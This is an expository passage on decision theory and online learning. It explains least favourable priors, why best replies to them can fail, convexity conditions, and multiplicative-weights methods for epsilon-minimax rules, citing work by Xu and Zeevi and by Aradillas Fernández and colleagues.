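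The learner covers each new element because the hindsight-best fractions always do. To bound the cost, suppose the expectation for one set starts at x. By Doob's inequality, a standard result about sequences of updated expectations, the probability that it ever reaches a level y is at most x/y. Its expected maximum is therefore at most x + x ln(1/x). The starting values add up to 1, so the expected total is at most 1 + ln m, or about 5.6 for 100 sets. By the theorem, some single algorithm has expected cost at most 1 + ln m on every such input. Kesselheim and colleagues use the same idea, with different details, for matching, load balancing and memory management.

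### From a prior to a procedure

Finding a least favourable prior may not give the learner a good procedure. In the two-decision bandit above, both decisions have an average loss of 0.04 under nature's best prior, so always choosing the first decision is a best reply. But its loss is 0.21 if the rewards are (0.57, 0.82). Priors that are only nearly least favourable can have even worse best replies. In the normal mean problem, the prior with τ = 10 has a Bayes risk within 0.01 of the value. The best reply to it is to estimate θ by about 0.99X, and the expected loss of that estimate grows without limit as θ moves away from 0.

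The first difficulty disappears when the average loss is strictly convex in the procedure. Suppose the game has value v, the procedure d* is optimal and the prior μ is least favourable. Under μ, d* has average loss at most v and every procedure has average loss at least v, so d* is a best reply to μ. A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser, so d* is the only best reply, and the learner can find it by solving the Bayesian problem for μ. Squared error has this property, which is why solving the Bayesian problem gave the optimal estimator, tanh(X), for a mean between −1 and 1. The payoff in the bandit game is linear in the learner's distribution, so it can have many minimisers.

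Strong convexity, which requires a minimum amount of curvature, also gives a bound when μ is only approximately optimal. If the Bayes risk of μ is at least v − ε, the average loss of d* under μ exceeds the minimum by at most ε, so d* must be close to the best reply. For squared error, the average squared difference between the two estimates is at most ε. This average is over data generated under μ, so the estimates can differ more on data that μ makes unlikely. In the example with τ = 10, X and 0.99X are close for likely values of X, but the difference grows with |X|.

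Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, use duality theory to go "from value to construction" for bandits and reinforcement learning with a compact decision space and model class. Their learner computes a new belief in every round instead of starting from a fixed prior. It finds this belief by approximately maximising a quantity that trades regret against information, then uses the Bayesian posterior under that belief to make its decision. The sum of these quantities over the rounds bounds the regret, even when an adversary changes the model from round to round. The decision-estimation coefficient is an upper bound on this quantity, so existing bounds on the coefficient yield explicit algorithms.

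For bandits with a convex loss in d dimensions, Xu and Zeevi give the first algorithm with finite running time that matches the best known regret, of order d^2.5·√T up to logarithms. Its running time is polynomial in T but exponential in d, so it is practical only in low dimensions. In their simulations of bandits with 0/1 rewards, a simpler version did about as well as Thompson sampling when the model was fixed and better when it changed.

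In classical statistical problems, a learner can avoid the topological and convexity conditions by choosing from a finite list of rules. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, assume n rules, expected losses between 0 and a known number M, and a way to compute the worst model for any mixture of the rules. The set of models may be infinite. They run multiplicative weights on the rules while nature responds to each mixture with the worst model for it, as in the proof by repeated play. After 2M² ln n / ε² rounds, rounded up, the average mixture's worst-case loss is within ε of the lowest any mixture can achieve.

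For M = 1, a million rules and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2,764 rounds. Finding the best single rule by brute force would require computing a worst model for each of the million rules. The bound is not tight, since the regret bound from the first section, with a larger step size, guarantees the same accuracy in a quarter as many rounds. The main limitation is the assumption that we can find the worst model, which may itself be a hard optimisation problem.

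As in that proof, nature's answers with equal weights form a near-optimal strategy for nature, which here is a nearly least favourable prior. This prior has at most as many support points as there were rounds, even if there are infinitely many models. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues warn against the common practice in econometrics of computing such a prior and then reporting the best reply to it. In one of their examples, a choice between two treatments, the best reply to a provably near-optimal prior is not a near-optimal rule. The learner should use the average mixture instead.

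If the learner may use infinitely many rules, a finite list gives no guarantee in advance. But the minimax risk over all rules still lies between the prior's Bayes risk over all rules and the mixture's worst-case loss, so the mixture's worst-case loss exceeds the minimax risk by at most the difference between the two. In the problem of a normal mean between −1 and 1, the best rule of the form cX is X/2, whose worst-case loss is ½. The coin-toss prior has a Bayes risk of 0.450 over all rules. A learner who doesn't know the rule tanh(X) can therefore use X/2 and know that its worst-case loss is within 0.05 of the smallest possible.
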